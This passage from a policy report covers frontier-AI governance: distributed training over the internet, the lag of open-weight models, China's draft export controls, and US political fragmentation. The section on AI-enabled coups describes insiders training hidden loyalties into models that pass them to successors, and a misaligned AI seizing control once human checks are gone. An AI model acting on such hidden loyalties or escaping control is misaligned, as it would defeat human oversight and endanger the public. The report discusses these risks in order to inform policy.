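Governments that buy AI would change their contracts first. A treaty with Washington can't stop a developer from choosing to withdraw, so terms on notice and continuity of service would have to bind the developer itself, even if it changes owners or moves its headquarters. A government could ask an independent custodian to hold a copy of the weights, which the government could run if the developer left. This would work only with enough chips and trained staff at home, so officials should test the arrangement once a year. The developer must also keep money or equipment where the government's courts can reach it, so that the government can collect penalties.

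The legal powers would differ too. Britain can place a failing energy supplier under a court-appointed administrator who keeps customers supplied, as it did with Bulb in 2021. A similar power over essential AI services would let officials keep a system running without nationalising the developer. Washington could attach conditions to exported chips that still apply if the owner moves. It could also grant a narrow, time-limited antitrust exemption that lets companies share safety tests while government observers are present. Amodei, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that companies should remain liable for careless harm even when they comply with AI laws. That liability would still be a check on any rules the companies write for themselves.

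Contingency plans should cover cases where a developer refuses an order, withdraws from a country or discovers a dangerous model before any government does. The planned US–China incident channel would connect two governments, but company employees may learn of an incident first, so officials need agreed contacts at each laboratory.

Government preparations for a company's departure could also make it more likely. A developer that expects its home government to seize it has a reason to move staff and computing abroad, so emergency powers should have clear triggers, compensation and court review. A broad antitrust exemption could instead unite several companies that governments can play off against each other into one bloc.

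A developer would show signs of escaping state control if it gave subsidiaries in two countries their own copies of its best models' weights and enough chips and staff to continue alone. The evidence would be stronger if one subsidiary kept operating after the other was ordered to stop. Opening another headquarters in Singapore or Abu Dhabi would be weak evidence. A comparable sign that private rules constrain developers would be a laboratory holding back a finished model because of a limit it shares with other laboratories, and letting outsiders confirm that it had done so.

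## Frontier AI built by open and distributed networks

In this branch, a frontier model comes from a worldwide network of participants rather than a company with owners and managers, and training would continue if any one participant, including the organiser, withdrew. No such network had produced a frontier model by December 2026. Two existing practices lead in that direction, and people often confuse them.

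In an open-weight release, one company trains a model in data centres it owns or rents, then publishes the weights. The company decides what to build, and its home government could stop it. In distributed training, many parties train one model together on machines in different places, linked by ordinary networks. Of the two, only distributed training could produce a frontier developer with no home state.

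Large companies can also spread a training run over several sites. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes how a 10-gigawatt run could be spread across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from community training over the internet, because using twelve data centres instead of one doesn't make a company harder to identify.

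### How machines train one model over the internet

A model learns in small steps. At each step, a machine processes a batch of text and calculates how to change every weight so that the model predicts the text slightly better. When several machines train copies of one model on different text, they have to combine their changes, or the copies will drift apart. Chips in a data centre update one another several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, but the internet is far too slow for that.

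For example, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending that much data over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 19 minutes. If each training step takes ten seconds and the machines synchronise after every step, they spend 99% of their time waiting.

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, makes these exchanges rare. Each machine trains alone for up to 500 steps, then sends the difference between its current weights and its starting weights. The network averages these differences to update the shared model, and every machine continues from there. At ten seconds per step, 500 steps take about 83 minutes, so with a 19-minute exchange the machines spend 82% of the time computing.

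Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo's developers found that training for 500 steps between exchanges reduced performance only slightly. Performance falls further as more machines join. Epoch AI extrapolates that a network of 10,000 machines would need about six times as much computing as a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

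Home connections are even slower. At a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, sending 140 gigabytes would take more than five hours, so networks also compress the data. They can use fewer bits for each number, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for a later exchange.

The training of Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, combined these methods. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that each participant sent one value in every 64, using two bits for the value and 12 for its position. This replaced 2,048 bits with 14, a 146-fold reduction that shrank each update from 288 gigabytes to about two. The machines computed for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds communicating.

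The 70 seconds does not fit the connection speed that Lidin and colleagues give. Each participant had to download up to 20 updates per round, or about 40 gigabytes, which would take more than ten minutes at the stated limit of 500 megabits per second. The limit may apply to each chip, or the unit may be wrong. Even at 500 megabits per second, the machines would have computed for roughly 60% of the time, so the method would work, but less efficiently than reported.

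Each participant in training Covenant-72B also needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips to hold the whole model. The start-up Pluralis Research avoids this requirement by splitting the model across machines. Each machine holds a few layers and passes its results to the next, so people can contribute with ordinary graphics cards.

### The largest runs so far

The table shows four runs that trained a model from scratch over the internet. The last column is an estimate that assumes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one).

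| Model and organiser | Parameters | Tokens | Participants | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 approved sites at once | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience, Nous Research (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved contributors only | 3 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B, Covenant AI (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 70, open to anyone | 5 × 10²³ |
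| Pluralis-8B, Pluralis Research (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 330 machines, open to anyone | 3 × 10²² |

Covenant-72B is the strongest of the first three. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, it scored 67.1%, compared with 32.7% for INTELLECT-1. A checkpoint from the first Consilience run scored 24.2%, no better than guessing. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%. Meta released that model in July 2023, so the best result from an open network in early 2026 was roughly level with that of a company model almost three years old.

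Pluralis-8B is a less impressive model but closer to a public network. *Agora* (2026), the paper on the system behind it, describes a 40-day run in which most of the contributors' machines used consumer graphics cards.

Distributed methods also suit reinforcement learning, because much of the work is generating attempts at problems, which machines can do without constant contact with each other. In INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to improve QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A network that starts from a company's model needs far less computing, but it depends on the company to publish that model. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a central facility.

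### Whether a network could reach the frontier

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs conducted over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute used to train frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. It found that the compute used in distributed runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier training compute had recently grown five-fold a year. If both trends held, distributed runs would catch up with frontier training around the middle of 2031.

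The two 2026 runs in the table fall below that trend. The largest runs in Epoch AI's estimate used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so growth of 20 times a year would have produced a run of roughly 10²⁵ FLOP by December 2026. Covenant-72B, which was already under way when Epoch AI published its estimate, used about a twentieth of that.

Bandwidth is probably not the main obstacle. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz (2026). Sending all of them at two bytes each would take more than 12 hours at one gigabit per second, but compression as strong as Covenant-72B's would reduce that to about ten minutes.

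Attracting enough chips will be harder for networks. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power to complete a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Training GPT-4's generation of models took a similar amount of compute. Bitcoin miners own equipment worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for a one-gigawatt AI data centre and a training run at today's frontier. From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that distributed networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, but will probably not reach the frontier this decade.

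Bitcoin may be too favorable a comparison for distributed AI training. Miners invest because the network pays them in a currency they can sell. A training network that gives its model away needs another source of funding. If it charges for access instead, it needs someone to run the business, whom governments can regulate.

A network also depends on suppliers that governments can put pressure on. Covenant-72B used Nvidia chips and storage from the American company Cloudflare. A program scored each contribution and chose which ones to include. People could join freely, but the organiser, Covenant AI, is a company, so the project still had a developer with a home state.

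### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models from companies are much closer to the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the date when a public closed model first matched each open model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true lag could be longer.

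How far open models lag behind closed ones depends heavily on the test. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably a better guide to how a model will handle unfamiliar work.

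Cybersecurity is currently the most important area for misuse. In October, Lee and Barry estimated that the best open model they had tested, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the frontier (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). In July, Britain's AI Security Institute had measured a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, 2026).

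In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared how well the two models could attack three simulated networks. Washington had barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 and one other model in June. Less than five months after that order, anyone in the world could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed about as well as Mythos 5 on these tests.

### What China's draft export controls would change

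Nobody can recall published weights, so a government or company that has a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro can keep it whatever Moonshot or the Chinese government decides. But Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek are Chinese companies, and their government can stop them from publishing future models.

Beijing has not decided how much openness it wants. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called in a July speech for China both to "encourage open source" and to ensure "security and controllability". Chinese policy has long aimed for both development and security without settling which takes priority.

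On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them in AI. Of the 40, the draft would ban exports of 14 and require a licence for 26, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026). Companies already have to register exports of these technologies, though the list is not yet final.

Two parts of the draft could directly affect open models. The first would ban the export from China of large models trained on "core data" and restrict the export of those trained on less sensitive "important data", according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Core data is a legal category for information vital to national security and the economy. Models trained on public web pages could probably still be exported.

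Under the second part, China would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for discovering vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). If officials apply these rules only to specialised tools, they will have little effect on open releases. But a general model that programs well can also find vulnerabilities, so a broad reading could cover most frontier models.

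Early signs suggest that releases will continue. An account affiliated with China's state broadcaster reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained permission to publish models openly and license them abroad. AsiaOne reported the same month that the draft exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than three weeks after the draft appeared.

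Even under a lenient system, a company that could once publish when it liked would need the state's permission, which the state could later refuse. The draft does not restrict websites, apps or programming interfaces, as *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains. Beijing could therefore stop the release of weights while Chinese companies went on selling access to the same models from their own servers. Foreign customers would then again face the risk of a sudden cut-off, which open weights avoid.

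Raschka's figures give a rough estimate of what would happen if Chinese companies stopped publishing. Kimi K3.1 Pro would remain available, but its lag would grow by a day each day from the current three months. If American open models stayed about six months behind, one of them would overtake Kimi around the end of February 2027. Open-weight models would still be available, but the best ones would be American and about six months behind instead of three.

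### Monopoly, misuse and responsibility

Open-weight models give customers an alternative to a few closed suppliers, often at a much lower price. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and estimated that DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost $0.28. Users can also run open-weight models privately and study how they work, and no supplier can alter or withdraw them.

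Competition from open models protects customers better than it prevents a monopoly on the frontier. If progress is slow, an open model that is three months behind keeps prices down, but if the leader's AI is rapidly improving its own successors, a three-month lag may mean a large gap in capability. The competition also lasts only as long as somebody pays to train open models, and so far that has mostly been companies with commercial reasons to give models away.

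The case against open release is that it is irreversible. A developer that keeps its model's weights private can monitor use, ban customers, repair weak safeguards and withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, the developer loses all of these options, and users can remove the safeguards. AISI found that the safeguards in the open models it tested in July offered little protection.

Open models help defenders too. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. Another commentator in the article, Papadatos, calls this overstated, because a hospital can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which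 can change its tactics in a week.

Events in the autumn of 2026 partly tested these arguments. Nathan Lambert, a defender of open models, had written that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic's Mythos model had leaked in April. He considered GLM-5.3 about as capable, and saw little sign of unusual harm a month after its release. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his view that open models accelerate an existing problem, but says he is nervous about it and doubts that "fine" was the right word.

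Lambert's evidence indicates that predictions of immediate disaster were wrong, but it covers only one or two months, and a count of disclosures cannot separate the effects of open models from those of closed ones. A good outcome in cybersecurity also would not show that publishing weights is safe in biology, because software companies can repair a flaw in days, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes months at best. The case for publishing weights is strongest where defenders can respond before a dangerous capability becomes public.

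Open release also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for harm. A court can identify a company that published the weights, although the company may be abroad and may have had no contact with the user who did the damage. With a mature training network, a court could face hundreds of contributors, each of whom supplied a small part of the computing and had no say over the model's use. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B both had identifiable organisers, so existing networks do not yet pose this problem.

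### Which policies fail and which still work

Most AI policy assumes that officials can give orders to developers. The table shows what happens to several policies when officials can do so only before release, or not at all.

| Policy | A company publishes its weights | A network trains the model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before release | Works if the company's own government requires it | Fails unless the participants choose to wait |
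| Suspending users' access | Fails after release | Fails if participants have the weights |
| Limits agreed between laboratories | Works only for companies that join | Fails |
| Compute limits enforced at large data centres | Works | Fails if the machines are in smaller sites |
| Controls on the sale of new chips | Works slowly | Works slowly |
| Faster repair of software flaws | Works | Works |

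Compute limits matter most for the joint agreement that MIRI drafted. The draft would ban training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. Covenant-72B used about half that much, so networks of this kind are already large enough to need monitoring under the draft's rules. Barnett points out that governments could respond by lowering the cluster size at which monitoring starts, but this would make inspections more intrusive. That is a reason for negotiators to set such limits while networks are still small and their organisers are easy to find.

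Faster patching is the best preparation because it also helps against human attackers and closed models. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. They did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Software makers can shorten the delay between publishing a fix and updating users without waiting for any agreement about open models.

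The lag also gives defenders a deadline for fixing weaknesses before open models can exploit them. Suppose closed models reveal a weakness in hospital systems, and hospitals need nine months to replace the equipment. If open models can exploit the weakness after six months, the hospitals are exposed for three months. Governments could therefore give hospitals, utilities and software maintainers early access to the best closed models, and plan for attackers to have similar tools within about six months. In biology, the equivalent precaution is to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which works whichever model a customer has used.

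American officials should also decide how to treat domestic open releases. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly did not cover open ones as of August. Officials could ask companies such as Amazon to submit models for testing before publishing the weights, while they can still fix any problems. A ban on open release would achieve less while Chinese companies keep publishing stronger models, and it would push American users who want open weights towards those models.

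Middle powers that keep an open-weight model as a fallback should not assume that Chinese developers will keep releasing replacements. The first warning would come if Beijing refused to register a leading model, or if Moonshot or DeepSeek offered its best system only through its own servers.

The most useful signpost for distributed training would be a run that uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about 20 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B. A network that finished a competitive model after its founding company had left would be stronger evidence of a developer with no home state. Until one of these happens, governments have little reason to restrict small volunteer projects, and restrictions could drive away organisers who now publish their methods and answer questions.

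## A divided United States

Domestic fragmentation is division inside a country so deep that the country cannot follow one AI policy. In this branch, the United States is divided in this way and can no longer assure others that its decisions will stand. A government needs others to believe this when it orders a laboratory to stop, bargains with China or promises an ally access to a model.

Ordinary polarisation doesn't count as division here, because whoever holds office still carries out a policy even if Americans disagree bitterly about AI. Working federalism doesn't count either. States may pass different laws, but everyone accepts who decides what, a company can obey all the laws at once, and whoever loses in court complies.

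### Five degrees of fragmentation

| Degree | What happens | United States in late 2026 | Sign of something worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differing state laws | States set rules that Washington opposes but cannot remove | Present but mild | Two states make incompatible demands of the same model |
| Conflict between branches or agencies | Courts, Congress or agencies block the president's AI policy | Present in particular cases | An agency ignores a final court order |
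| Open conflict between government and developers | The government punishes a leading developer, or a developer defies an order | One major case, in the courts | A developer keeps a model that the government has ordered it to hand over |
| Disputed national authority | People disagree about who can give federal orders | Absent | Two people claim the presidency, and agencies split between them |
| Break-up | Some states reject the federal government altogether | Absent | A state seizes federal property or data centres |

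A country can skip degrees of division. For example, a disputed election could leave national authority in doubt within weeks, even if the states had identical AI laws and every developer was cooperating. Nothing that happened in 2026 suggests that the United States will break up.

### State laws that Washington has failed to override

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers, and gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It gives them only 72 hours to report and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, from November 2026. A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster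 described it in July as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

These three state laws are close to working federalism. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's deadline, and an audit done to comply with Illinois law doesn't violate New York's. The dispute is over whether states may have such laws at all.

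In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against a proposed ban on state AI regulation. By November, Republicans were seeking support for new wording (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needs Congress or the courts to override state laws. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), and Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* describes a court fight over Colorado's law.

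The most serious attempt in Congress came on 4 June 2026, when Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In return, the leading laboratories would undergo audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

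Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard is possible. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any bill must also get past a president who wants light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so the state laws will most likely stay in force for the next two years while the federal government keeps objecting to them.

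### Data centres and the midterms

Opposition to data centres grew faster than any other political threat to American AI in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 by March. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) found these groups in 49 states and statewide moratorium proposals, from both parties, in 14. Maine came within one House vote of adopting a moratorium, and New York later adopted one that stops new projects for a year.

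The table's first- and second-quarter figures come from Data Center Watch, with the second quarter's as reported in TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The third-quarter figures come from another tracker, Relae. The number of projects is from Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026), and their value is from McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

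| Quarter of 2026 | What the count includes | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Second | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Third | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

The third-quarter count is narrower, so the table doesn't show that opposition is fading. On Relae's own measure, cancellations doubled. The first two rows probably overstate the damage, because a project that starts six months late counts in full. Data Center Watch also sells reports on the political risks to these projects, so it has a reason to emphasise those risks.

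In October, 50% of Americans opposed a data centre within three miles of their home, up from 28% in January, according to Politico's *Poll* (2026). Candidates noticed, and nearly all of the 579 campaign advertisements in close races that mentioned data centres were hostile to them. Democrats ran almost 80% of the 579. However, the poll question was about people's own neighbourhoods, and someone who opposes a data centre nearby may be happy to have it built in another state.

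On 3 November, Democrats critical of data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, ending long periods of Republican control (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026). The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for a pause in construction. Local measures were on the ballot in 13 states, and voters sided against data centres almost everywhere (Ruddock, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot*, 2026). Ruddock is sympathetic to the opponents but concedes that one issue rarely decides a statewide race, and voters were also angry about prices and corruption.

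Local governments in the United States have long controlled land use, so most of this is ordinary federalism. It becomes fragmentation if so many states refuse data centres that the federal government cannot get the computing power its policy requires. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that some governments now restrict data centres before anyone has proposed one, which is a step in that direction.

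### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two then disagreed about its terms. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose (Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026)).

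The talks failed. In February 2026 Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

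Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite rulings. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as illegal retaliation for the company's opinions, and blocked Trump's government-wide ban. Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a danger, and wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

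In October Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes any American company to punishment for refusing a Pentagon demand (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to hear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

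This conflict between a government and a developer is open but contained. Both sides took it to court. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reported that a Pentagon official insisted after Lin's decision that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, but that could be true in law, since the second designation was still in force. The two sides also kept cooperating on testing models before release and on the White House's voluntary safety accord.

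### Mixed signals from Washington

In October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. These actions are somewhat at odds with the White House accord a few weeks earlier, which had left companies largely to police themselves. But the commission routinely investigates companies, and there is no sign that one agency was trying to block another.

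On 12 November Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five developers in San Francisco, asking the court to halt further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports that the nonprofits are relying on California's laws against unfair business practices. They will probably lose, because judges seldom stop an industry because its own executives have warned about it. If they won, a court applying one state's law would set national AI policy, at least until an appeal.

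Trump's own statements have varied too. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. In November he agreed with Xi on the need for "joint guardrails", yet Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders on the 19th that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". These changes of tone make it harder for officials, companies and foreign governments to tell which policy to follow, though they don't by themselves amount to a divided country.

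### How much division slows building

Opponents of data centres can delay the computing power that developers need for training, and they can also frighten lenders. Smith reports a $2.5 trillion fall in technology shares in the days after the midterms, although share prices move for many reasons.

The effect on the contest with China would take years to show. By Segal's figures, the United States had five times as much AI computing power as China in May 2025. If China doubled its computing power every year while domestic opposition held American growth to 50% a year, China would catch up in about five and a half years. If American growth stopped completely, China would catch up in about two years and four months.

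American data center growth is not close to stopping. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* reports that construction starts are still rising steeply despite the moratoria and cancellations. Uko (2026), in *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*, likewise reports growing investment. A developer blocked in one county can try another. If it builds abroad instead, the computing power still exists, but the US government has to share control of it with a host government.

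### Promises that a court or a state can undo

Other governments already know that the next president may abandon a treaty. In a divided United States, the president who made a promise may also be unable to keep it. Suppose a president promised China that no American laboratory would exceed a limit on training. A laboratory could sue, and a judge might rule that the president had no power to enforce the limit. Chinese officials would then have to decide whether the president had ever meant to keep the promise.

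Divided government can also make a promise to allies stronger. While different parties control Congress and the White House, a law guaranteeing allies notice before another cut-off like the one in June would need support from both parties to pass or to repeal. Passing it would be the hard part, and McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found members more willing to regulate AI but unlikely to do so quickly.

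### AI-enabled coups

Division matters most if the strongest AI systems could help someone take or keep power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that such systems could, even in an established democracy. They start from the point that every ruler so far, even a dictator, has needed soldiers to fight and officials to administer, and these people can refuse. Filan's (2025) interview about the paper, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, also begins with how coups work without AI.

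Once AI surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, Davidson and colleagues see three new dangers:

- A leader could replace people who might refuse with AI systems built to obey that leader alone.
- Someone inside a developer could train a hidden loyalty into a model. If that model helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and armed forces might adopt the systems without knowing.
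- A few senior people in a company or government could have sole access to the most capable systems, and use them to plan and prepare before anyone else had anything comparable.

*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) distinguishes three ways AI could enable a coup. Plotters could subvert an existing army, a private group could build its own AI-controlled force, or elected leaders could use AI to dismantle the checks on them. The last seems the most likely in a divided country, because elected leaders already hold office and could present each step as a response to obstruction.

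By the same argument, the mere possibility is dangerous. A party that loses an American election is normally out of office for a few years. If each party believes that the winner might use AI to stay in power for good, each has a reason to seize control of the systems first or keep them from the other. They could do this even if neither wanted a coup.

A coup by machines alone is implausible for now because the necessary systems don't exist. Software cannot occupy a capital, and today's armed forces still consist mostly of people. But plotters need far less than a robot army if AI can disable communications and identify which commanders will go along. Competition is another obstacle, because several American laboratories are similarly capable and open-weight models follow within months. Sole access would therefore be hard to keep unless progress sped up sharply.

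Plotters would also have to trust the AI. If they remove the people who could refuse their orders, they also remove the people who could stop a misaligned system, which might then take control of the country. This risk makes a lasting human dictatorship less likely, but a takeover by a misaligned AI would also be dangerous for everyone else.

The most practical objection is that precautions can conflict. Davidson and colleagues want developers to share frontier systems with several parties so that nobody has sole access, but each additional party increases the risk of a leak. The Pentagon dispute involves a similar choice. Limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons would make a coup harder, but if a company writes and enforces them, its chief executive gains a veto over the armed forces. If the government can remove the limits at will, they don't protect anyone from it. Rules set by Congress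 would avoid both problems better than a contract can.

### The case for division

The United States built the world's leading AI industry while its politicians were deeply divided. Anyone who argues that this division will end the country's lead has to explain why it hasn't so far.

Division also limits the harm from a bad national policy, because states and judges can obstruct it. If Congress had passed the 2025 ban on state regulation, California might not have been able to require incident reports, and nobody else would be learning from the results. Lin's ruling protected a company that had criticised the government.

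This argument is persuasive about differing state laws and about courts that check the president, because in both cases somebody can still make a final decision. It is much less persuasive about a dispute over who the president is. It also depends on having time to notice and correct mistakes. The Anthropic litigation began in March and was still unresolved in December, and frontier models changed several times in those nine months. If AI began advancing much faster, courts would be ruling on systems that nobody used any more.

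### A disputed election during a rapid advance

The dates below come from existing law on the 2028 presidential election. The assumptions are invented, and the inferences are what would plausibly follow from them.

| Date | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2028 | An American developer's AI takes over most of its research, and its lead over rivals begins to grow | Assumption |
| 7 November | Two states decide the election, both by tiny margins, and both candidates claim victory | Assumption |
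| Late November | The developer tells officials that its newest model can break into almost any network | Assumption |
| Early December | The outgoing administration, which supports one candidate, orders the developer to give it sole access | Assumption, and the legal power is contested |
| A few days later | The other candidate says the order is a plot to overturn the result, and the developer asks a court to block it | Inference |
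| 13 December | States must have certified their electors | Existing law |
| Mid-December | One court upholds the order and another suspends it | Inference from the two Anthropic rulings |
| 6 January 2029 | Congress counts the electoral votes, and can reject some only if both chambers agree | Existing law |
| 20 January, noon | The president's term ends. If nobody has qualified to succeed, the Speaker of the House is next in line | Existing law |

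By mid-December the developer has two conflicting orders. If it complies with the administration, officials who back one candidate have the best hacking tool in the world during a recount. If it refuses, the developer's unelected chief executive controls access to the model for six weeks. The least dangerous course is for a judge to leave the model where it is, forbid anyone to use it against domestic networks, and give both parties the logs, but the judge would have to understand the problem in a few days.

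Foreign governments would also be unsure who spoke for the United States. If Chinese officials used the incident channel after a suspicious intrusion, they could not be sure that the American who answered would still represent the government on 21 January. An ally might get two different replies to the same request.

The chance of all three events is 1% using invented odds of 20% for such an advance during the transition, 10% for a seriously disputed result and 50% for the dispute spreading to control of AI. The true figure could be higher because the three are linked. An advance that raised the value of winning would give both candidates more reason to contest a close result.

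### Planning value for Washington

Congress should settle who can give orders to an AI developer between a presidential election and the inauguration. A short law could require officials to notify the congressional leaders of both parties of any emergency order covering a frontier model. It could also send legal challenges directly to one named court and end the order on inauguration day unless the new president renews it. Early 2027 is the best time to pass the law, because neither party will know yet which of them it would restrain.

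Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a centralised government AI project have a team to prepare for internal power grabs and a board of technical experts, with authority from Congress, that could approve or reject new training runs. A smaller version of the board could review emergency orders even if AI development stays in private hands. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Excluding one of the leading laboratories from military work makes that harder.

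These measures could backfire, because a law that describes how officials may take control of a model might give them a power that courts would otherwise have denied. The clearest warning sign would be an agency that kept enforcing an order after its final appeal had failed.

### Planning value for state governments

States could agree on a single incident report that meets the requirements of California, New York and Illinois. This would take little effort and would weaken the argument that state laws create chaos. Contradictory demands would strengthen that argument and help Washington win the case for overriding all the state laws.

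Governors who promised a pause on data centres have to decide what would end it. If they set conditions that a developer can meet, such as supplying its own electricity, projects that residents would accept could still go ahead. In September Trump said that opponents of data centres wanted to be "backwards and poor", but in October he suggested that developers pay communities a "dividend". If several large states adopted open-ended bans, a federal law overriding them would become more likely.

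### Planning value for allies

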